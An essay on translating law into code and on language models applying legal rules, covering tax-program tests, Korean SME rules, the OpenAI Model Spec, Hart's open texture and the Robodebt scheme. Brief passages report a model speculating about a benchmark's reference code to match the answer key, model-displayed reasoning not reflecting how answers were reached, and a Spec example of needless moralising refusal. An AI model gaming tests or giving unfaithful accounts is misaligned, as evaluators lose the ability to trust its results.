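The function contained a comparison that always failed, so it sent everyone out of the room. Three of the four answers were right by accident, and Wiles accepted the translation.

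Another sentence obliged a manager's secretary to write down whatever the manager had to do. The program did not check whether the person was a manager. In a comment beside one test, the model had correctly written that no duty arises because Dave is not a manager, but the output below contradicted it. Wiles noticed this error and the earlier one, along with a third, only while preparing the paper.

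GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these four sentences illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is now. Newer evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who took 50 random lines from tax programs written by Claude Opus 5.5. They had an AI tool either prove that each line always gives the same result as the reference program or find an input for which it doesn't. The tool proved 43 lines equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of errors by Opus, and the seventh because of an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

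Ordinary tests can easily miss such errors. The sample returns that guided the repairs for 2024 ran about 95% of the form's lines but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at a condition. The held-out returns ran only 73% of the branches. For example, the $10,000 minimum in the tax deduction above makes no difference to anyone with an income below $600,000. If a model left out the minimum and every sample taxpayer earned less than that, the program would still get a perfect score.

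### Why a test needs an agreed answer

Repair works only if someone already knows the right answer. Accountants had worked out the answers for the held-out tax returns, but many legal questions have no such answer, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* shows with the Korean rules on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). SMEs get advantages in tax, public procurement and finance, and listed companies state in each annual report whether they are SMEs. The study compares encoded rules with 10,901 of these statements from 2015 to 2023.

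Korea replaced its size criteria for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in 2015. A transitional provision, in an addendum rather than the main text of the decree, let companies that had been SMEs under the old criteria keep that status until 31 March 2018. Adding this provision to the researcher's hand-written rule raised its agreement with the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. A program based only on the main text would have been readable but would have ended some companies' SME status three years too early.

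The addendum is also ambiguous about companies whose transitional protection ended in March 2018. Another provision gives companies that outgrow the criteria a three-year grace period, which either began for these companies at that point or was no longer available to them. They remained SMEs until 2021 on the first reading, but only until 2018 on the second. No court or ministry has decided the question.

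The researcher, who is not a lawyer, had encoded the stricter reading. The two readings give different results for 189 of the companies' statements, and 130 of those fit the stricter one. A practising lawyer also preferred the stricter reading. This is useful evidence of how companies understood the provision, but they could all have misunderstood it. The evidence is also fragile, because the split was close until the researcher corrected errors in the data.

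In the next part of the study, language models wrote the rules. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs matched the researcher's hand-written rule in 98.9% of cases but the companies' statements in only 89.0%. A developer who tested against the hand-written rule would report near-perfect accuracy. Errors by the model and the researcher don't explain the whole remaining gap. The hand-written rule leaves out the requirement that an SME be independent of larger companies, and this omission seemed to explain about a third of a sample of its mismatches with the records.

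The choice of test answers matters more when repair is automatic. If the tests use the strict reading, the system will reject any program that uses the lenient one until the model rewrites it, and the finished code will not show that the two readings existed. Whoever wrote the tests has then interpreted the law, perhaps without realising it. The Korean repair tests did include the strict reading, but the researcher left out some boundary dates that allow two readings and recorded them as questions of interpretation. An agency could do the same for every doubtful provision and send the list to its lawyers before the repair starts.

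Models may also try to match the answer key. In a related test on German hospital rules, a model wrote notes in one response speculating about "the benchmark author's reference code". The researcher had discarded an earlier round of runs because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of its 78 logs.

### Applying the text afresh in every case

An agency could avoid translating a statute into code by giving a model the statute and the facts of each case, but the answers can vary between runs. When Jurayj and colleagues gave o3 each of 100 tax cases twice, the two amounts differed in 42 cases. With GPT-5 they differed in 18, and in nine others GPT-5 gave the same wrong amount twice. Writing a new program for each case was no more consistent, as GPT-5 produced two working programs with the same result in only 36 cases. For a program to make decisions predictable, the agency has to keep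 using the same one.

Exceptions to exceptions are a particular difficulty. In July 2026, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, published tests of eight models on 225 scenarios, though not every model took every test. The scenarios covered two requirements for British citizenship, an insurance policy for construction projects and an invented law on spacecraft crews. Under the invented law:

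- crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A);
- people aged 60 or over are exempt (B);
- the age exemption does not apply to orbital missions (C);
- anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D).

An applicant therefore passes this part of the law if the following formula is true:

```
A or (B and not C) or D
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of D, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs. In March 2026 it decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. Simpson and colleagues then ran the seven failures ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. A prompt that stressed the exemptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but led the model to accept 20 people who did not qualify.

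In April the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt and model name, and Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right. A newer model, Opus 4.7, got all 68. GPT-5.4 missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March and none in April. Today's models are probably better still. But an applicant rejected in March could have passed in April even though the law had not changed, and the researchers found no announcement of a change to the models. An agency could prevent this by running its own fixed copy of a model, but it would also keep the old errors.

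Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells the alternative, an engine that applies formal rules. The engine scored 225 out of 225, but this proves little because its answers were graded against its own rules. It also beat three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks, although much of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from the format of the prompts.

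### Legal alignment

A model that reads norms as text needs some guidance on how to behave when those norms conflict or do not cover a case. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the right values. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey legal alignment, a research programme that draws on law for this work. Legal alignment concerns the design of the AI systems themselves, whereas regulation such as the AI Act imposes duties on the companies that make and use them.

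Law can supply a language model's values, so that the model would follow the rules that would bind a person in its place. For example, an assistant in a benefits office would refuse to show someone a neighbour's file, as a clerk must.

Law can also supply methods of interpretation. Suppose an assistant is instructed to count "wages, pensions and other income". Lawyers traditionally read the general words at the end of such a list in light of the specific ones before them, so a regular rent payment probably counts and a birthday present probably doesn't. Kolt and colleagues cite an early study that applied guidelines like this one to the principles companies write for their models.

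Legal institutions can serve as a model for how AI systems and people work together. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as employees. It limits their authority, sometimes requires them to ask before acting, and regulates when they may delegate a task. The same questions arise when an AI system delegates work to other AI systems.

The main argument for the programme is legitimacy. Companies write most of the principles that models follow today, with little public participation. In a democracy, laws come from a process that is at least meant to be open and accountable, and courts have tested them in real disputes. Legislatures also update laws, so the standards for a model that follows the law would change as society's views change.

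This argument is strong for the content of the law but weaker for its application. Someone still has to decide which country's law the model follows, which areas of law matter, and whether it should follow the law's wording or its purpose. Kolt and colleagues list these as design decisions. Judges also disagree about wording and purpose, but they publish their judgments and a higher court can correct them, while a developer may make this choice in a configuration file. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, are also hard to apply to machines, and law often reacts late to new technology. The survey presents legal alignment as a minimum that other methods should complement.

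### Constitutions written by companies

AI companies already publish texts that resemble legal ones. Anthropic calls its text for the Claude models a constitution. The original version included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, it gave little guidance on conflicts between its values. The revised version is meant to correct this and no longer incorporates the Declaration or Apple's terms.

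OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that works much like the hierarchy from constitution to ministerial order. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply unless someone changes them. A user can change the default tone just by writing in a different style, but must explicitly ask the model to depart from its default on truthfulness.

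The Spec also has aids to interpretation similar to those used in law. Its preamble sets out OpenAI's goals and helps resolve ambiguities, like the preamble of an EU regulation. Short examples show a right and a wrong answer to the same request, somewhat as precedents do. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The right answer provides it, while in the wrong one the model first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI compares these functions to a written constitution and case law.

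The comparison has limits. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve it. The company collects public comments, but the public has no vote and no court hears appeals. A new sentence in the Spec has no effect until the company trains a model on it or supplies it as an instruction. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour.

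An agency that builds a benefits assistant on such a model counts as a developer in the chain of command. Any statute it pastes into its instructions therefore has only the authority of a customer's instruction and ranks below the company's hard rules. The two will rarely conflict, since those rules also prohibit the model from breaking the law.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Spec was revised because models need good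 judgement in situations their instructions do not address. In legal terms, the Spec has moved some way from rules towards standards.

How far it has moved is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. That matters more in a text built on standards, where examples are the main way to find out what a word such as "care" requires.

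OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec using scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. The company reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the improvement arises because older models are tested on policies written after their release. OpenAI writes the text, trains the models and chooses the scenarios, so the test is closer to an internal audit than to a court's review. A few examples per statement also cannot show whether a model treats similar cases alike. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

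### Choosing between code and text

Code is more predictable once an agency has approved it, but a model can write different code each time. In the Korean study, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given exactly the right provisions and wrote 12 programs for the companies under the transitional provision, three for each of four years. Depending on the program, the results matched the researcher's reading for 74% to 100% of those companies. An agency can examine such programs and choose one before it decides any cases. If a model instead reads the text for each case, the agency discovers the variation in the decisions themselves.

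The two methods also produce different kinds of explanations. A tax program can list every line it calculated, so a taxpayer can find where her figure went wrong, though she cannot learn from the list why the developer wrote that line as they did. A language model can write her a letter in plain language that responds to her circumstances, but Kolt and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model displays often does not reflect how it reached its answer. A model's letter to the 59-year-old pilot might have explained that he had no licence, which was true but legally irrelevant.

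Text seems much easier to amend than code, since an agency only has to replace the old paragraph, while code requires someone to update both the program and its tests. That extra work may soon be small if a model can write and repair a tax form's program automatically. Transitional rules complicate amending text, because a case from last year may still fall under last year's law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites a test on almost 52,000 Chinese civil judgments in which nine models strongly favoured the newer law.

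The biggest difference is who interprets the law. When a model translates the law into code, the interpreters are the model, the people who write the program's tests and, if the agency is careful, a lawyer who reviews both the program and the tests. They finish before the first case arrives, and others can check their work. A model that applies the legal text directly interprets it anew in every case, following a company's specification as well as the statute.

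For rules made of numbers and exceptions, such as those on tax or the electricity discount, having a model write code that lawyers check looks clearly better than having it apply the legal text directly. For standards such as "undue hardship", a model that reads the text could take into account a debtor's medical bills, which the poverty-line test ignores. But the tests described here cover only rules with definite answers, so they do not show whether a model would give those bills the weight a judge would.

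The two methods can also work together. In another experiment, Jurayj and colleagues gave the models statutes that people had already translated into Prolog, along with five solved cases, so that the model only had to express the facts of the new case. This reduces the interpretation left to the model but does not eliminate it. In the housing allowance example, even if the program contained the right income limit, the model would still have to enter the €360 for unused holiday as either monthly income or a one-off payment.

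## What is lost when law becomes code

Whoever applies the housing allowance rule has to decide whether a €360 payment for unused holiday counts as monthly income. A caseworker or judge can wait until someone makes a claim, but a developer has to decide before then. Some legal theorists argue that when this decision is made in advance, the law loses something that better programming cannot restore.

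### No vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park to explain why rules leave such questions open. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) called the clear cases the core of the meaning of "vehicle" and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later wrote of the "open texture" of rules, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

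Logic cannot settle the doubtful cases. If roller skates are vehicles, a rule against vehicles keeps them out of the park, but someone has to decide whether they are vehicles and take responsibility for the consequences. Hart thought that such a decision could be rational, but that its soundness seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be. Skates are probably fine if the rule exists to keep the park quiet, but they may not be if it exists to protect toddlers on the paths.

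Suppose the city installs a camera and an automatic barrier at the gate, and a developer writes:

```
vehicle = has_wheels and weight_kg > 40
barrier = closed if vehicle else open
```

Bicycles and skates get in, but a powered wheelchair, which can easily weigh 100 kilograms, does not. A court could wait to decide about wheelchairs until someone brought a dispute, but the barrier has to open or stay closed when the first wheelchair arrives.

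Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, give the example of traffic law, which often lets drivers overtake only if there is "a suitable gap" in front of the road user they want to pass. A program must specify that gap as a distance, which varies with speed, acceleration and the weather. They recommend that several people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague passages and write down their own readings before anyone programs the rules. If the reviewers cannot agree, the developers can implement every reading, tell users that another reading is possible, or have the system call in a person.

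Running every interpretation of a rule would be useful even in a simple benefits program. If a claimant qualifies whether or not the €360 counts, nobody needs to decide how to classify it. If the interpretations give different results, a caseworker should review the claim.

However, this only catches doubts that somebody had beforehand. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with a harder case, in which residents want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, did not think it obvious that the rule kept the truck out, although a truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone can fix a core of clear cases. On Fuller's view, nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without considering the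 rule's purpose. The truck is a worse problem for the developer than the skates, because she might well list skates as doubtful and refer them to a park keeper but would hardly think to list trucks.

More exact language does not remove the difficulty. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) argues that Hart's case for judicial discretion rests mainly on policy, not on the nature of language. The 40-kilogram limit shows why this matters. It is clear, but it still excludes the wheelchair because whoever set it was not thinking of wheelchairs.

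Legislators sometimes accept a few such results in return for predictability. Schauer holds that legal systems can choose how formal to be, and a formal approach suits the large part of administrative law that is arithmetic. *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) cites New Zealand's Rates Rebate Act, which gives low-income homeowners a tax rebate. A government team rewrote the act as pseudocode and then in Python, and considered this feasible for rules that establish entitlement from factual information and prescribe a process that officials repeat often. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes how the Dutch tax authority runs its tax rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule consists of a result and its conditions.

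This answer is good for the calculation but weaker for the facts that go into it. In the housing allowance case, someone has to decide what counts as income before the arithmetic can begin.

### Decisions that nobody announces

COHUBICOL, a research project led by the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, raises a different objection about legal effect, which is a change in someone's legal position, such as the loss of an entitlement, that follows from a valid legal act. According to COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, people with the power to make such a change do so by declaring it, as when a judge gives judgment or two parties conclude a contract. The change does not come from a physical cause or a logical inference. Diver, who wrote for the project, contrasts legal effect with a speed bump, which enforces itself.

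Legal norms cannot enforce themselves, and this protects people. Before a statute has consequences for a particular person, someone has to read the text, apply it to that person and announce a decision. The person affected can propose another reading, and an independent court settles the disagreement. COHUBICOL connects this arrangement with the printing press, which put distance between legislators and their readers and so made interpretation unavoidable. The project also holds that norms nobody can contest in court are not legal norms but "discipline, management or administration".

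When a legal rule is written as code, it is interpreted once, before it is applied to any case. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024) quotes and responds to Hildebrandt's claim that code-driven law folds "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". An official who refuses a housing allowance has to issue a decision, and a court can annul it if the official had no power to make it. In a fully automatic system, a database field changes to "refused" and the payment is not sent, before anyone has considered how the rule applies to the claimant's case.

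Diver raises another problem for governments that want to enact code as the law itself. Suppose the coded allowance has a gap and a court fills it with a written judgment. Someone, probably a programmer in the administration, then has to interpret the judgment to turn it into code. If a claimant disputes that interpretation, the court can only write another judgment. Diver concludes that coded rules should never have legal effect.

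The objection identifies a real danger, but it is slightly misleading to say that code applies itself. A government chooses to run the program and to treat its output as a decision, and the law can attach conditions to that choice. The Spanish administration still had to answer to judges in the dispute over BOSCO, the electricity discount software. But that dispute took years, and in the meantime a household wrongly refused the discount had to pay full price unless it got the refusal reversed some other way.

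Sileno replies that people can dispute a program much as they dispute a text. They can ask whether its makers considered all the relevant facts and rules, and whether they formalised them correctly. Code seems certain only when people forget what can go wrong with it. If he is right, people lose legal protection when a government stops them from contesting the result, which it could also do with decisions on paper.

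Code can also advise without deciding. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter whom Diver cites, wants computers to help people follow cross-references and exceptions. He distinguishes what an act says from what a person's rights are. Diver agrees that some encoding strengthens legal protection. The UK's public database of legislation, for example, labels the parts of each statute, which makes precise searches possible. Drafting software can also find references to provisions that do not exist, and in both cases the text remains the law.

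Advice can still have the effect of a decision, as it could on the bankruptcy websites. Diver mentions benefits calculators whose results people treat as legally accurate even when they are wrong. The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur would therefore treat the app as the law and put it under democratic control, which is nearly the opposite of Diver's conclusion. Le Sueur is more realistic about what claimants experience. But Diver has the better argument about whether the program's output should count as law, because if it did, a court would have no separate standard by which to call it wrong.

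### Discretion at the counter

Officials who deal with the public, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, seldom apply rules alone. In the passage that Diver quotes, Lipsky accepted that they handle most cases in standard ways but thought they must stay open to the possibility of special circumstances.

Universal Credit, a UK benefit, was designed to be digital from the start. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the rules as coded in the system diverged from the legislation. Staff might have worked around some of the errors, but the design did not let them. For instance, they could not accept a claim earlier than usual where fairness justified it. The charity did not blame digitalisation as such, and thought that more careful design could have avoided some of the problems.

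Consistency serves equality only if the program compares the right things. Two claimants with €1,610 in the database get the same refusal, although one earns that amount every month and the other has received a single payment for unused holiday. Human officials, however, are inconsistent. Sileno notes that different people can frame the same case differently, and Amsterdam's caseworkers show that discretion can conceal bias. A claimant who faces an unsympathetic caseworker might well prefer the program.

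Automation may not reduce discretion. Diver raises the possibility that officials will exercise discretion more often, to correct automatic results that miss the complexity of a case. If the system offers no proper way to make these corrections, officials will make them out of sight, and the administration will become less transparent than it was on paper. An override button that requires a written reason would be preferable to a rigid system or a secret workaround.

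### When a breach is justified

Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, discuss people who knowingly break a rule. They distinguish between checking compliance after the event and deciding beforehand whether to comply. Research on computer models of legal reasoning has concentrated on checking compliance, which is a judge's task. A system built for this task can detect a breach but usually cannot determine whether it was a mistake, a gamble or an act of conscience.

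Two anonymised cases show what a program misses if it only compares conduct with rules. A doctor helps patients to die in a country where this is a crime unless the sole purpose is to relieve pain. A cryptocurrency firm knowingly handles payments for groups under sanctions, such as ransomware hackers. Such a program would treat the two alike. But the doctor took no money and practically asked the authorities to prosecute him, while the firm was presumably betting that the profit would exceed any fine. Its reasoning resembles a fare dodger's. If the fine is €10 and inspectors catch one passenger in ten, travelling without a ticket costs €1 on average, so it pays whenever the ticket costs more.

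Ceci and Bianculli represent the doctor's case as a network of arguments in which "Causing death to remove pain is not murder" and "Causing death is always murder" attack each other. Neither prevails until someone ranks the values behind them. The first prevails if personal freedom ranks above social security, here meaning the protection of society, and the second prevails if the ranking is reversed. A program can easily work out the result, but someone has to supply the ranking, which is what people disagree about.

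The doctor is also an awkward example of a justified breach. Juries acquitted him several times, but one eventually convicted him of second-degree murder after he gave the lethal injection himself. Ceci and Bianculli are more persuasive when they argue that many apparent breaches are really exceptions. Lawyers limit a rule where applying it would defeat the principle behind it, so someone who departs from the wording may still be acting lawfully. The paper also predicts, without offering evidence, that systems built for blind application could push a society towards thoughtless conformity.

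The difference between a breach and an exception is especially important for public bodies. An agency lacks a doctor's freedom to follow his conscience and accept the punishment, but it may have to depart from a lower rule to follow a higher one. For example, an electricity company that granted a large family the discount after BOSCO's income check failed would have broken the ministerial order but complied with the decree above it. A system built only to enforce the order would record this as an error, although a clerk following the order would also have rejected the family.

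### Softcoding

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose keeping legal parameters, such as thresholds and conditions, outside the program, where users can inspect and change them. They developed this idea, which they call softcoding, while working on a prototype of a toy robot that roams a family's rooms, takes pictures every few seconds and plays songs for children it recognises. Under the GDPR, parents have to consent on behalf of younger children, but the age limit differs between countries. The paper gives it as 15 in France and 13 in Belgium.

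If a developer hardcodes the French limit, someone has to replace the robot's software when the family moves to Belgium. A softcoded robot detects its location and looks up the limit in a public document that both people and machines can read, so its program doesn't have to change.

For the housing allowance, such a document might contain these lines:

```
income_limit = 1400
count_one_off_payments = yes
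```

The claimant, who earns €1,250 a month, would learn from the second line that someone had chosen to count her holiday pay. If she reran the calculation with "no", she would find she was €150 below the limit, and she could use this in her appeal. If a court agreed, the agency would only have to change one word.

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues also want users to be able to disobey. They use the legal scholar Karen Yeung's example of a car that stops automatically at red lights. A driver on an errand of mercy could switch the car to a different set of rules or override the default. They argue that people need this freedom to act as moral agents, and that societies need civil disobedience in order to change. However, drivers who are merely late would have the same freedom.

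A benefits office could not give users that much control. A claimant who could change the official income limit could award herself public money. She could have the right to inspect the parameters and try out others, but the agency, the legislator or a court would have to keep control of the official ones.

Softcoding also does not solve the problems of interpretation, as its proponents acknowledge. The GDPR lists several legal grounds for using personal data, such as consent or a legal obligation, without ranking them. A program that selects a ground automatically has to test them in some order, and a wrong choice can be expensive. The Greek data protection authority fined a company €150,000 that had relied on its employees' consent when a different ground applied. Publishing the order of the tests would make it easier to criticise but would not make it more correct. And if the designers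 of the housing allowance had never thought about one-off payments, the claimant would find nothing about them in the document.

### Normware

Sileno assumes that any part of a system may turn out to be wrong. He proposes "normware" as a third level of computer systems, alongside hardware and software. It consists of directives about how to behave, what counts as what, and what to expect. A code-driven system carries out its instructions exactly. In a code-guided system, which Sileno prefers, other directives can modify or override the instructions. Designers therefore have to specify the points at which people can intervene and who has the power to do so.

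Courts can intervene by hearing an appeal against a single decision or by quashing the process that produced it. In the housing allowance case, an appeal could suspend the refusal and refer the classification of the €360 to an official with the power to change it. This would change the result for one claimant. If a court later held that holiday pay is never monthly income, it could quash the rule. The program would stop using the rule, and the agency could search its records for other people it had refused for the same reason.

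This design answers much of COHUBICOL's objection, because it restores an interval between the rule and its effect in which people can argue. It would also give staff, such as those at Universal Credit, an official way to depart from the program. But directives will conflict, and people can dispute the rules for resolving those conflicts. Waiting is not neutral either. Sileno points out that when one directive requires an action and another forbids it, a system that does nothing has obeyed the prohibition. If an appeal freezes the housing claim, the claimant gets no money, as if the agency had already won. The designers need a legal decision on whether to pay her in the meantime.

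The claimant also has to know that she can appeal, and someone still has to turn the court's judgment into a new rule, which raises Diver's difficulty again. Sileno's paper is conceptual and does not test a working system. He notes that none of the many languages for encoding norms has gained general acceptance, so an agency building such a system would have no agreed notation to use.

### Objections to encoding and objections to finality

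The arguments about legal effect, discretion and justified breach are mainly arguments against making the program's result final. They are much weaker if an official with enough time, information and authority can depart from the result, and if a court can set it aside before it does harm. An official who has two minutes per case and must explain every departure to a manager does not meet that condition.

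Open texture is a reason to doubt that any program fully states the law. Even a program that runs several readings contains only those its makers thought of, and they will not have anticipated a case like Fuller's truck. This is a reason to keep the text as the law and treat the code as an interpretation of it. It doesn't rule out using code, since a manual that requires caseworkers to count holiday pay also fixes the reading in advance.

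Legislators who expect a law to be automated may stop writing rules that are hard to automate, even if the code will only advise. Diver quotes an account of Danish policy under which legislation should, whenever possible, use simple rules and unambiguous terms to reduce the need for professional discretion. New Zealand's project on machine-readable rules found them difficult to produce unless the policy had been developed with that purpose in mind. If a legislature replaces "undue hardship" with an income limit to make a law easier to automate, the law will no longer protect a family with high medical bills and an income above the limit, so neither an appeal nor an override will help them.

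Diver presents this as a risk and does not show that it has already narrowed anyone's rights. Simple rules can also help claimants work out what they are owed without depending on an official's sympathy. That is a good reason for a legislature to choose an income limit, but whether a program can calculate hardship has no bearing on whether hardship should count.

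## Who answers for the interpretation written into software

A legislature that wants to replace "undue hardship" with an income limit has to publish a bill, debate it and vote on it. In the bankruptcy experiment, a law student and a programmer could make the same change in an afternoon without telling anyone. A debtor ruled out by a limit in a statute can find out who voted for it, but she may never learn about one that exists only in a program.

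This is a problem of legitimacy, of whether the people who make a rule have the right to make it. It arises even when their choice is sensible. For example, there is more than one reasonable way to decide which week a lorry driver's Sunday night shift belongs to, and somebody has to choose, but voters never authorised a software company to do so.

### Code as law and programmers as lawmakers

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in a 1999 book about the internet. He argued that software regulates behaviour online alongside legislation, markets and social norms. A website that requires a verified name ends anonymity on its pages as effectively as a statute would, but it prevents anonymous use in advance, whereas a statute usually punishes it afterwards. Koulu points out that if Lessig is right, writing code amounts to drafting legislation without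 the political constraints on a legislature.

Lessig's phrase "code is law" only partly fits benefits software. He was describing code that regulates people whether or not a law exists, while a benefits program is supposed to apply an existing statute. That makes the problem narrower, because a court can compare the program with the statute if it can find out what the program does.

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) applied a similar argument to American public administration. US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and this procedure replaces a hearing for each person the rule will affect. Citron argued that programmers routinely alter policy when they translate it into code. The coded rule that decides people's cases has then never gone through the public procedure, and courts cannot easily see how far it departs from the rule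 the agency adopted. This gives programmers a large power to make policy, and hardly anyone can review how they use it. They seldom seek this power. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the wrong rules that programmers embedded in benefits systems more often resulted from mistakes or inattention.

Citron also explained why American courts are badly placed to correct this. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh the cost of an extra procedural safeguard against its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to work out how a benefits program reaches its results. The expense looks absurd if one claimant has lost $600, but if the same line of code has cost 2,000 people $600 each, the expert could help them recover $1.2 million. The fee is the same however many cases the program decides, but a judge who hears one claimant at a time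 weighs it against that claimant's loss alone.

Article 25 of the GDPR already requires controllers to build transparency into their processing, but Koulu objects that this makes only the finished product transparent, not the process of designing it. Under the official guidelines, transparency by design largely means telling people clearly how their data is used, and an organisation can demonstrate it with performance indicators. The information need not cover how the designers set priorities, what they dropped to stay within the budget or whom they imagined as the typical user. Koulu therefore wants transparency of design, so that outsiders can see these choices and ask to take part in them.

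She is right about the gap in the GDPR, but information about the product can be more useful than she allows. Civio found the fault in BOSCO, Spain's electricity discount software, from documents alone. How much each kind of transparency helps depends on where the legal norm got lost, which differed between Colorado, Australia and Finland.

### Colorado: rules that no statute contained

Colorado introduced its Benefits Management System in 2004. County workers enter a family's details, and the system determines whether the family qualifies for food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits. Citron reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that were not in federal or state law.

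The programmers received the norm intact and changed it. County workers were unlikely to catch the change. A moderately complex application could take them through 80 screens, and they had to copy data from one screen to another by hand, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). A worker with a queue of such applications has little time to check the result against a statute.

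In 2008 Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million because of errors in processing food assistance. That sum also reflects ordinary processing mistakes, so it does not measure the harm done by the invented rules. It compensated the federal government, not the families. The system still had problems after those rules were gone. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) described cases in which the system had used out-of-date financial information or given people the wrong deadline for a reply.

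### Robodebt: an unlawful rule, programmed as ordered

Australian benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what the recipient earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began an automated search for people who had under-reported their wages. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

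1. The program took a person's wages for the whole year from the tax office.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the report was correct.
5. If the person did not prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and starts university in January. She then has no wages, reports this truthfully and receives a student benefit of $500 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume that a student can earn $400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and that each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

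| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her real wages | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | none claimed | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $200 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the department would claim $3,900 from a woman who owes nothing. Another student who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and concealed it would have the same tax record and owe $3,900. The program could not distinguish the two from the yearly figure.

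Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In 2014, around 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one period to the next, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry. The department also left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes for wages going back to 2010–11, so people who had thrown away their payslips could owe money because the department had divided their annual income by 26.

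### What happened to the legal advice

Robodebt's developers seem to have built what officials asked for. Communication of the legal norm had already failed between two government departments. Human Services ran the benefits system, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that an internal Human Services paper set out the scheme's main features in June 2014 without identifying the legislation as an obstacle. Social Services sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation.

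The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard that Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful. Social Services had advice that answered the question but did not hand it over, the broadcaster SBS reported from the hearings. The inquiry nevertheless found that a general manager at Human Services knew Social Services considered averaging unlawful.

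In March 2015 the proposal went to a cabinet committee as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. It mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that the general manager had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the two departments prepared the submission.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal administration, had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. By then, critics were publicly questioning whether averaging was accurate or even legal. According to the inquiry, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that it concerned a different proposal. They also provided new advice supporting the scheme, but this advice was wrong, and a lawyer had written it under pressure. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded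 that the scheme complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made no finding of corruption against four other people, and it did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

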